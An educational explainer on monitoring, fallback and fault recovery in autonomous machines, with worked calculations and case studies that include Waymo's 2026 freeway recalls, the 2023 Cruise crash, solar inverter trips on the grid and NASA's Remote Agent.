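*Conformal prediction* sets a threshold from recorded scores, with a guarantee about how often it will be wrong. Suppose engineers collect 99 scores from normal operation, sort them from lowest to highest and want at most 5% false alarms. They set the threshold at the 95th score. A new normal case joins the 99 to make 100, and it is equally likely to hold any position in the ranking. It exceeds the 95th calibration score only if it ranks 96th to 100th, which has a probability of 5 in 100. For n scores and an error rate α, the threshold is the score in position

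k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The proof does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score. Random scores would satisfy the guarantee but would catch only 5% of unfamiliar moments.

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all possible calibration sets. For nine in ten sets of 99 scores, the true rate lies between about 2% and 9%. The number of scores also limits how low a false alarm rate the method can guarantee. With 99 scores the limit is 1%, and guaranteeing 0.0095% would take about 10,500 scores. Using 10,500 consecutive camera frames from one sunny afternoon would not work, because the frames are nearly identical.

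The guarantee holds only if the new case is interchangeable with the 99 calibration cases, as if all 100 had been drawn from the same source. An unexpected event breaks this assumption, so the guarantee limits false alarms in ordinary conditions but does not ensure that the monitor detects the event. Engineers can instead calibrate on 99 recorded failures so that the monitor misses at most 5% of failures, but this limit holds only for failures like the recorded ones.

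Over a long deployment, ordinary conditions change as well. If a dirty lens raises the scores until 20% of normal cases exceed the threshold, the false alarm rate is four times the 5% the monitor's makers promised. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the threshold after every case, which keeps the long-run error rate near its target however conditions change. The method requires feedback on which decisions were errors. If every alarm were counted as an error, the threshold would rise through a week of snow until the monitor almost stopped giving alarms, even though the car still could not handle the road.

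### Waymo's closed lanes in 2026

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed parts of American freeways in 2026, according to the company's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA. On 11 April a driverless car in Phoenix passed ramp closure signs without recognising them and entered a planned construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

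On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. According to the report, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

Because Waymo owns every car, the recall consisted of new software. The update improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher among hazards and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and allow more remote assistance for cars inside a zone. It began installing the update on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

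The next recall lists eight more entries between 1 October and 6 November (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco encountered a *traffic break*, in which police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that crews can clear the road ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The car tried to pass the police cars and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo updated its software that day to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days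 later, three more of its cars drove into freeway lanes that cones marked as closed.

ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways, for both testing and rides, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The same day, Waymo paused freeway rides in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, though it kept testing there with trained staff at the wheel. California's ban lasts until the company shows that it has corrected the problems. Potter adds that the department wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has set no timetable.

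Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November. According to Rivers, both apparently cover the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. The other concerns cars that did not stay stopped at junctions where a police officer or city worker was directing traffic by hand. Waymo had solved the second problem before it filed. As of 30 November it had no permanent remedy for the first and was keeping its cars off freeways in the interim.

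None of the autumn's eleven closed-lane entries caused a collision or an injury. The spring recall lists thirteen cars in 38 days and the autumn recall lists eleven entries in 40 days, but judging whether the June software helped would require the freeway mileage for each period.

### Failing to notice and choosing badly

A car can drive into a hazard because its software did not detect it, or because the software detected it and the planner chose badly. An empty Waymo car made the second kind of error on 20 April, in the same month as the Phoenix entries, when it came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers a similar fault, in which cars that had stopped for a school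 bus set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

| Incident | Did the software detect the hazard? | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| School buses (recall of December 2025) | Yes | Stopped, then set off too early |
| Phoenix ramps, 11 and 19 April | No, it did not recognise the closure signs | Drove into the construction zone |
| Flooded road, 20 April | Yes | Slowed down but drove on |
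| Bay Area lanes, 18 May | Unclear; the recall gives both causes | Drove between the cones |
| Traffic break, 6 November | Not public | Tried to pass the police |

On the flooded road, the planner needed a rule to stop for water that might be impassable. A better monitor would not have helped, because the car had already detected the water. Until it had a final remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. In Phoenix, the planner had no information about the closure, so even a perfect set of priorities would have made no difference. A novelty score might not have helped there either, because ramps, signs and cones are common sights for these cars. A list of planned closures would have been more useful.

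The two failures can be hard to tell apart when the perception software is uncertain. Suppose it estimates from camera images that a lane has a 20% probability of being closed. Driving on at speed does 100 units of harm if the lane is closed, and slowing down does 5 either way. The average harm from driving on is 20, so the car should slow. But if the perception software passes on only the most likely label, "open", the planner will not slow the car. The log then suggests that the car failed to detect the closure, although the software had the evidence and discarded it. Waymo's June update takes this kind of uncertainty into account by slowing the car when it *may* be in a construction zone.

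People often respond to doubt in the same way. Hogan was confused on first encountering a traffic break in California and did not know what it was, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car.

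## Fallback behaviour and the choice of a safe state

An alarm helps only if the machine has something safer to do and enough time left to do it. Engineers therefore give most autonomous machines a *fallback*, a simpler behaviour such as braking to a halt, for when the normal one is no longer trustworthy. They have to decide when the machine should switch to it and what state the machine should end up in.

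### Handing over in time

The standard design is the *Simplex architecture*. A capable controller, perhaps a neural network, runs the machine in normal conditions, although nobody can fully verify that it is safe. A simple controller that engineers have verified waits in reserve. A switch connects one or the other to the motors, and repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The capable controller proposes an action.
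2. The switch predicts the state that this action would lead to.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the machine carries out the action.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over at once, while recovery is still possible.
5. When the machine is safe and stable again, the switch can hand control back.

Step 3 looks ahead because a machine that has not yet hit anything may already be unable to avoid a crash. A short plan must end in a safe state for the same reason. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the simple controller, starting from that state, keeps the machine in recoverable states. The switch also needs an extra margin for the distance the machine travels between checks, which is 1.5 metres at 15 metres per second and ten checks a second.

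The safety proof covers only the simple controller and the switch. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that engineers can therefore change the capable controller without repeating the proof, which matters for a machine that gets new software every few months. They add that engineers should still have some confidence in the capable controller itself.

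The difficulty is working out which states are recoverable. Engineers can calculate the whole recoverable region in advance, but for complicated machines the calculation is often infeasible, or its result is so cautious that it excludes many safe states. Alternatively, the machine can simulate its fallback from the current state while it runs. This works for more complicated machines, but the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts. The problem is still open. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the description of the recoverable region limits how good a safe switching rule can be.

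Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need to verify the reserve controller beforehand. The software checks each recovery plan as it arrives and stores the latest one that passed. If the reserve controller then produces a plan that fails the check, the machine follows the stored one. In their simulations of groups of F-16 fighter jets, neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably avoided collisions.

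If the switch returns control as soon as the state is recoverable, the capable controller may steer straight back to the edge of the recoverable states, making the machine jerk between the two controllers. Many designs therefore keep the fallback active until the machine meets a separate release condition. A strict condition reduces working time. If a false alarm occurs after every 10 hours of operation, a machine that waits an hour for a person to reset it is available 91% of the time, while one that resets itself after a minute is available 99.8% of the time.

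### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* replaces the sudden switch with a gradual correction. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the method. Engineers define a safety margin h(x) that is positive when the state x is safe, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. Every action must then satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows with h. The margin can shrink quickly far from the edge, only slowly close to it, and not at all at the edge, so it never becomes negative. If the controller proposes an action that breaks the condition, a filter replaces that action with the nearest one that satisfies the condition.

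Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes respond after 0.5 seconds and then slow it by 6 metres per second squared:

stopping distance = 15 × 0.5 + 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres

The margin h is the distance to the obstacle minus this stopping distance. Because a command takes effect half a second late, the software applies the condition to the position the car will have reached by then. If the car brakes at b metres per second squared, the distance to the obstacle shrinks at 15 metres per second and the braking distance shrinks at 2.5b, so h changes at −15 + 2.5b. If engineers choose α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes b ≥ 6 − 0.2h.

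| Distance to obstacle, still at 15 m/s | Margin h | Least braking the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 56.25 m | 30 m | None |
| 46.25 m | 20 m | 2 m/s² |
| 36.25 m | 10 m | 4 m/s² |
| 26.25 m | 0 | 6 m/s², the most the car can do |

A Simplex switch with ten checks a second would not intervene until about 27.75 metres, and would then brake as hard as possible. The filter starts braking earlier and more gently. Engineers can tune it, for example by choosing α(h) = h, which lets the car keep its speed until 41.25 metres but leaves less room for error. The condition also pushes the machine back if noise carries it slightly past the safe boundary, because the margin must grow when h is negative.

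Both methods depend on the numbers in the model. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 45 metres to stop. A switch that still assumed 6 would wait until the obstacle was 26.25 metres away, and the car would hit it at 10.6 metres per second. The filter leaves more room because it begins braking at 56 metres, but its guarantee no longer holds either. Assuming the worst grip on every road would be safe, but the car would brake much earlier than necessary on dry ones.

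### Runtime assurance in service

*Runtime assurance* means checking and correcting a controller while it works. In its best-documented success, the controller it corrected was a human pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over the Arizona desert passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

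The designers ranked their requirements in an unexpected order: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. To find out when an intervention would bother pilots, researchers in 1995 had them dive at the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. Based on these tests, the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would scrape the ground. At the student's average rate of fall, the aircraft would drop at least 1,350 feet in that time.

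Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's fighter command, reports that its automatic ground collision avoidance system performed 1,670 pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. By the rule of three, this gives 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in about 560 activations. The service record is more persuasive, because an unconscious pilot cannot avoid a crash any other way. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

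Auto GCAS also switches itself off when a system it relies on fails. If its estimate of which way is up were wrong, it could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

Barrier functions are used on a smaller scale. Outside users run programs remotely on the Robotarium, a laboratory of small mobile robots, and a barrier-function filter screens the commands those programs send to the robots. ASTM has published a runtime assurance standard for unmanned aircraft that gives makers a way to certify controllers they cannot verify by traditional means.

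### What counts as safe for a car

Pulling up is a safe response to a dive because the sky above an aircraft is usually empty. The equivalent for a self-driving car is the minimal risk condition, which a Level 4 car must reach without human help. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that SAE International's standard defines this only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk need not be minimal.

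Some places are better than others for a car to stop, but the better ones take more driving to reach. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, graded its fallbacks accordingly. The scale appears in a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) published in a filing with California's utilities regulator.

| Degraded state | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
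|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Finishes its shift, then goes for service |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip under stricter limits and returns for repair |
| 3 | A fault that puts its driving ability at risk | Pulls over at the roadside and parks |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system and steers clear of places such as junctions |
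| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The scale covers faults in the car. Cruise had separate rules for collisions, under which the car either stayed where it was or pulled out of traffic, depending on what it had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car without passengers waited at a red light in San Francisco next to a Nissan with a human driver. Both set off when the light turned green. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. While she was in the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. She did leave that lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the Nissan's. Koopman and Exponent give the sequence, here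 in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph. The Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph in the next lane. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to command braking and steering. |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software classifies the collision as a side impact. |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
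| 1.78 | It comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, with her underneath. |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the motion. |
| 5.8 | The software detects that one wheel's rotation no longer matches the others and begins to stop the car. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). |

She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

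The software worked out which part of the car had been hit from the last tracked position of the object it struck. Just before the collision, the laser scanners detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and wrongly treated the collision as a side impact. Its rules then called for a stop in the outermost lane, whereas a frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the edge of the lane mislabelled, and the software rejected the spot. Exponent found no evidence that any sensor or computer had broken, or that a software fault had contributed.

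A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The dragging ended when a check unrelated to detecting people compared the wheels with one another, found a mismatch and triggered a stop. Without that check, Koopman writes, the car might have gone on for as much as 100 feet.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent judged that the car might not have been able to avoid the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman, citing data from the same analysis, argues that the car would not have hit her if it had braked the moment she entered its lane. There is little dispute about the dragging. Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

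In Simplex terms, the fallback behaviour shared a weak point with the normal one, because the car chose to pull over using the same tracking that had just lost a pedestrian. Pulling over would have been reasonable with nobody near the car. Koopman recommends that a car move after a collision only once it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone under the car. Staying put briefly until remote staff had looked would also have prevented the dragging. Koopman suggests that public anger over earlier Cruise cars that had stopped and blocked traffic may have favoured a design that cleared the road quickly.

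Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 vehicles and described a software update that would have kept the car still. The company estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total, which gave them a chance of between about 5% and 39% of meeting the flaw, so road testing would probably not have found it.

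Cruise's handling of the crash further damaged the company. When its staff first briefed state and federal regulators, they did not point out the dragging and instead relied on a video, which poor internet connections disrupted. On 24 October California suspended the company's permit for driverless cars, and two days later Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

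### Machines that cannot simply stop

A parked car stays parked without doing anything. A two-legged robot in mid-stride has no such state available. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the ground and it is walking at 1 metre per second, it can come to rest only by placing a foot about 0.3 metres ahead of that centre:

distance = speed × √(height ÷ gravity) = 1 × √(0.9 ÷ 9.81) ≈ 0.3 metres

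If a walking robot's motors lock or lose power before its foot lands, it topples onto whatever is in front of it. Even a robot standing almost still has little time to react. If it is balanced on a point with its centre of mass 2 centimetres to one side, the centre of mass will be 20 centimetres off after about 0.9 seconds. The fallback controller therefore has to make the robot take at least one more step, which requires working legs, a current estimate of its balance and firm ground. Ames and colleagues apply barrier functions to the related problem of a robot crossing a series of stepping stones without missing one.

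An aeroplane needs forward speed to stay up, so it can't stop in mid-air. Hobbs and colleagues describe fallbacks that end in repeated motion, such as a circle in clear airspace for an aeroplane or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. A drone with rotors can hover, but only while its battery lasts. For example, if a full charge gives 25 minutes of flight, and the drone must fly 900 metres to its landing site at 10 metres per second and then descend for half a minute, it needs two minutes of flight, or 8% of a full charge. Each minute it hovers while waiting for instructions uses another 4%. Engineers can define a margin h as the current charge minus the charge needed to land, and apply the barrier condition to it.

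Two dangers can also require different fallbacks. One experimental system for aircraft has a separate recovery for each danger and deals with the most critical one first, as a human pilot would. If the aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area, it avoids the ground and may cross the boundary. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

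### Protective disconnection and the Blue Cut fire

The safe state for grid equipment is usually to be disconnected. Relays isolate short circuits, and generators and other devices disconnect automatically when voltage or frequency leaves a set range. This protects the device, but the grid loses the power it was supplying when the grid is already in trouble.

On the morning of 16 August 2016, a wildfire broke out in the Cajon Pass in southern California and spread towards a corridor of high-voltage lines. The lines had 15 short circuits that day, and the protection systems cleared each of them normally. But after one of them, at 11:45, the grid lost 1,178 megawatts of solar power over a wide area, according to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). The solar plants had stopped by themselves, even though the fault had not disconnected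 any of them.

The cause lay in their *inverters*, the electronics that turn the direct current of solar panels into the grid's alternating current. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, traced the loss to three responses:

- About 700 megawatts disconnected because inverters measured a frequency of 57 hertz or less, at which their settings told them to trip within 10 milliseconds. The grid's true frequency, normally 60 hertz, never fell below 59.867.
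- About 450 megawatts came from inverters that stayed connected but stopped supplying current because the voltage was too low. Their output took about two minutes to return.
- About 100 megawatts tripped on excess current inside the inverters, for reasons that the manufacturers were still investigating.

The fault caused the false reading by distorting the voltage wave. One cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds at 60 hertz and 17.5 at 57 hertz, so a distortion that delays the end of the wave by 0.9 milliseconds can make a device that times a single cycle read an emergency frequency on a healthy grid. The fault lasted about 42 milliseconds, four times the inverters' delay before tripping.

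The wait before tripping was short partly because many manufacturers misread the rules. NERC's standard listed an instantaneous trip at 57 hertz, and they took this to mean that their inverters *had to* trip there. NERC recommended stating that inverters outside the range *may* trip if necessary to prevent damage. It also reported that the manufacturers concerned would add a delay so that inverters could ride through (stay connected during) a brief disturbance.

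About two-thirds of the lost power returned within five minutes, and the grid's frequency recovered after seven. There was no general blackout, but when the utility and the grid operator investigated, they found eleven such events between August 2016 and May 2017.

### From solar farms to data centres

The delay dealt with one false reading, but large losses continued. One occurred during another Californian wildfire in October 2017 (NERC, *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report*, 2018), and three more events followed in the state (NERC, *April and May 2018 Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbances Report*; *San Fernando Disturbance Report*, 2020). In May 2021 the problem appeared in Texas, where NERC (2021) found that solar plants up to 200 miles from a fault had reduced their output. That spring and summer, more than 100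 large Californian plants did the same, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar inverter reactions to forest fires analyzed* (2022).

A widespread loss of generation in Utah in April 2023, described in NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report*, followed the same pattern. The American Public Power Association summarised the cause as unreliable responses by the protection and controls inside each plant to a fault elsewhere. The western grid had four more disturbances in 2024. WECC, which oversees reliability there, records in *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* that the grid's protection system again worked properly each time.

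| Date | Disturbance | What the grid lost |
|---|---|---|
| 16 August 2016 | Blue Cut fire, California | 1,178 MW of solar |
| 9 October 2017 | Canyon 2 fire, California | About 900 MW of solar |
| 9 May 2021 | Odessa, Texas | Over 1,100 MW of solar |
| 25 March 2024 | "Vincent", western grid | 1,046 MW of solar and wind |
| 12 May 2024 | "Red Butte", western grid | 532 MW of solar |
| 20 May 2024 | "Windhub", western grid | 698 MW of solar, wind and batteries |
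| 22 July 2026 | Northern Virginia | 3,800 MW of data-centre demand |

The last row reverses the pattern of the others. When the voltage dips, a data centre can protect its computers by switching to its own batteries and generators. Nothing has gone wrong for its owner, but the grid suddenly has too much power instead of too little, which pushes up frequency and voltage. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, reports that the July loss was the largest of its kind in the history of PJM, the operator of the grid that includes Northern Virginia. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, whose title gives the lower figure, notes that NERC had already investigated a similar event in 2024.

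Regulators were trying to deal with the problem before the July loss. NERC issued recommendations in September 2025, and NERC (2026) acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted the losses of demand seen to date. Replies to the recommendations showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures, so on 4 May 2026 NERC issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven mandatory actions. These included obtaining each site's protection settings and studying how its controls respond to faults, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that these losses of demand happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond.

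In mid-July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write binding standards (Patel 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The Virginia loss came less than a week later. Draft standards passed a final industry ballot by mid-October and would apply to computing sites of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to the commission in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

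### Cautious and permissive thresholds

Triggering a fallback involves the same trade-off as responding to a monitor's alarm. If a needless fallback causes a loss of F and a missed one causes a loss of M, the system should fall back when the probability of real danger exceeds F ÷ (F + M).

The consequences of false alarms and missed detections differ widely between machines. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors. A door that reopens needlessly is a minor annoyance, but one that closes on a person is more serious, so the sensor should react to the slightest sign. In the fighter jet, failing to detect an impending collision kills the pilot, yet the designers kept false alarms extremely rare. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off and lose its protection. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller safety buffers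 for low-level flying, which gives less protection but fewer interruptions.

The threshold at which a device disconnects to protect itself should also depend on how many devices share its settings. If one solar inverter trips needlessly, the grid easily makes up the shortfall. Disconnection on a large scale can be disastrous, and power plants that disconnected as voltage rose contributed to the Iberian blackout of April 2025. If thousands of inverters with the same settings trip on the same fault, the harm can be far more than thousands of times as great, so the threshold for each should be higher. Owners have little reason to raise it, because they pay for a burnt-out inverter but not for a blackout, and this is an argument for binding rules. The rules can't simply forbid disconnection, however, because equipment that stays connected through a severe fault may be destroyed and then be unavailable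 for months.

Waiting for better information can sometimes reduce both kinds of error, if the danger does not grow in the meantime. An inverter that can tolerate a few distorted cycles can check its frequency reading again with little harm. Once the Cruise car had stopped, standing still for a few seconds would not have made things worse for the woman, apart from the risk of another vehicle hitting the car, and remote staff had a connection within five seconds of the impact. The diving F-16 had no time to wait, so its designers fixed the manoeuvre in advance and concentrated on deciding the latest moment to start it.

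## Diagnosing faults and recovering without a technician

A fallback leaves a machine safe but idle, and usually somebody has to come and get it working again. A machine meant to run for months must do most of that work itself, through a process engineers call *fault detection, isolation and recovery*. It detects that something is wrong, works out which part is responsible, and then resets the part, replaces it with a spare or carries on without it.

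### What automatic repair is worth

Suppose a robot fails once in every 24 hours of work and a person needs two hours to repair it:

availability = 24 ÷ (24 + 2) = 92%

Suppose a robot fails once a day and a technician takes 120 minutes to repair it. If the robot fixes 90% of its failures by itself in five minutes, the average repair takes 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 120 = 16.5 minutes. Availability rises to about 99%, and the robot needs a technician once every ten days on average instead of every day.

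Failures that still need a person cause 12 of those 16.5 minutes. Cutting automatic repair time from five minutes to one would therefore add only about 0.2 percentage points to availability. Raising the share of automatic repairs to 99% would add 0.7 points and reduce technician visits to one every 100 days. The calculation also assumes that a technician is nearby. If the robot has to wait 12 hours for one, availability falls to about 94%.

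A robot that fails at random once a day on average, and fixes 90% of its failures itself, needs a person about every tenth day. It has only a 5% chance of running for a month without one. To raise that chance to 90%, it would have to fix 99.65% of its failures. It must also detect them. A robot that stalls at 6 p.m. on Friday without raising an alarm, and stands there until 8 a.m. on Monday, loses 62 hours, about as much as a month of daily two-hour repairs.

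### Reasoning from a model of the machine

The simplest recovery software pairs each symptom with a fixed response, which works poorly when several faults produce the same symptom. *Model-based diagnosis* software instead uses a description of how each component behaves when it is working and when it is broken, and infers which faults would explain the readings.

NASA tested the method in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, a probe it had launched the previous October to try out new technologies. The software, Remote Agent, had a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone. As Bernard, Gamble and colleagues describe in *Remote Agent Experiment*, it repeated this cycle:

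1. The executive sends a command, for example to switch off the camera. Livingstone predicts from its model what the sensors should now report, such as an open switch and no current.
2. Other software converts the raw readings into broad terms, so that 0.3 amps becomes "some current".
3. If the readings contradict the prediction, Livingstone searches for the most likely combination of faults that would produce all of them.
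4. Using the same model, it finds the cheapest series of commands that would meet the executive's goal despite the fault, and passes on the first command.
5. The executive carries out the command, and Livingstone checks the result.
6. If no remedy works, the executive drops the plan, puts the spacecraft in a safe waiting state and requests a new plan that does without the broken device. The planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce one.

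The search in step 3 favours explanations with few faults, because several independent faults at once are unlikely. Suppose a switch ignores one command in 1,000, and two sensors, one for the switch's position and one for the current, are each wrong one time in 500. After a command to switch off, the readings might be:

| Position sensor | Current sensor | Most likely explanation | Next most likely |
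|---|---|---|---|
| On | Some current | Switch stuck on (1 in 1,000) | Both sensors wrong (1 in 250,000) |
| On | No current | Position sensor wrong (1 in 500) | Switch stuck and current sensor wrong (1 in 500,000) |

The position sensor gives the same reading whether the part failed to move as commanded or the sensor itself is faulty. The software should send the command again in the first case and ignore the sensor in the second.

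Livingstone's model of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft had 57 components, each with up to nine possible conditions, for a total of about 3 × 10³⁰ combinations. The program ruled out many combinations at a time instead of checking each one. For example, if the sensor showed current flowing to a camera that should have been off, the switch and the sensor could not both be working, so Livingstone could discard every combination in which both worked.

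The model included the direction in which each thruster turns the spacecraft but deliberately left out the force. This was enough to identify suspect thrusters from the direction of a pointing error. A diagnosis also needed only enough detail to choose a remedy. In a simulated failure, the readings showed that one of two thruster valves had stuck closed but not which one, and the same change of control mode fixed either fault.

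Every component that could fail also had an "unknown" condition for unforeseen behaviour. This is of little help to a planner, but diagnosis software can at least stop relying on the part.

A repair can cause new problems. On Deep Space 1, the motors that aimed the engine and those that turned the solar panels shared an electronics board, so resetting the board to fix the engine temporarily cut off control of the panels. Recovery software therefore has to check how a repair would affect everything else the machine is doing.

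### What happened on Deep Space 1

The engineers could not count on real faults occurring during the test, so they faked the sensor readings of four. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), the software handled all of them:

- When the camera seemed stuck on, it made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera was using.
- It restarted an electronics unit that had stopped working.
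- It identified a failed sensor as the problem, and not the device the sensor was measuring.
- It compensated for a stuck thruster by switching to others.

The real failure was in Remote Agent itself, which did not turn off the ion engine as planned on the morning of 18 May because two parts of its executive were each waiting for the other. The fault had never occurred in about 3,000 runs on the ground. By the rule of three, this gives 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than one run in 1,000, but it appeared within a day of the start in space.

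Livingstone could not repair the fault because its model covered the spacecraft's hardware but not Remote Agent, the program Livingstone was part of. JPL credited Remote Agent with supplying a list of possible causes. According to the fuller account by Bernard and colleagues, engineers gathered information through low-level commands, stopped the experiment and found the error that afternoon. They quickly wrote a correction, but the project's managers decided not to send it because there had been too little time to test it.

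The team instead prepared a new six-hour test overnight and ran it on 21 May. This time a sensor value never reached Remote Agent, and the engineers never determined why. Resending such values at intervals would have prevented the problem. Remote Agent met all its objectives in 35 hours of operation. This is good evidence that the method works on faults its designers had modelled, but little evidence of how it would perform over months of use. *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches* reported encouraging results from a stronger version of Livingstone on the Earth Observing-1 satellite, again with simulated faults.

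### How robots fail in the field

Spacecraft engineers can list the parts of their machine and the ways each might break, but ground robots also have to cope with mud, stairs and operators. Carlson and Murphy logged the failures of 13 mobile robots for *Reliability Analysis of Mobile Robots* (2003) and found a mean time between failures of about eight hours, with availability below 50%. These figures imply that the average failure put a robot out of service for more than eight hours.

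*How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (2005) combined ten studies of 15 models of ground robot, including those that searched the ruins of the World Trade Center. The mean time between failures was 6 to 20 hours. The main source of failures varied by study. In one, half were in the *effectors*, the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings, while in another 54% were in the control system. Other common causes were limited radio range and designs that suited only a narrow range of conditions.

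In June 2015, 23 teams competed in the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, run by the US defence research agency in Pomona, California. Each robot had an hour for eight disaster-response tasks, such as driving a car, turning a valve and climbing stairs, while its operators worked out of sight over a deliberately poor data link. Many of the walking robots fell, and a robot that needed people to pick it up lost ten minutes. Only CHIMP, a four-limbed machine from Carnegie Mellon University that could roll on tracks, got up unaided after a fall. The winner, DRC-Hubo from the South Korean university KAIST, reduced its risk of falling by kneeling and rolling on wheels wherever it could.

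*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Atkeson et al., 2018) collects the teams' own accounts. Operator errors caused many of the failures, and Atkeson and colleagues judged better interaction between people and robots to be the most cost-effective improvement. Robots that checked commands before carrying them out would have avoided some falls, at lower cost than improving their balance.

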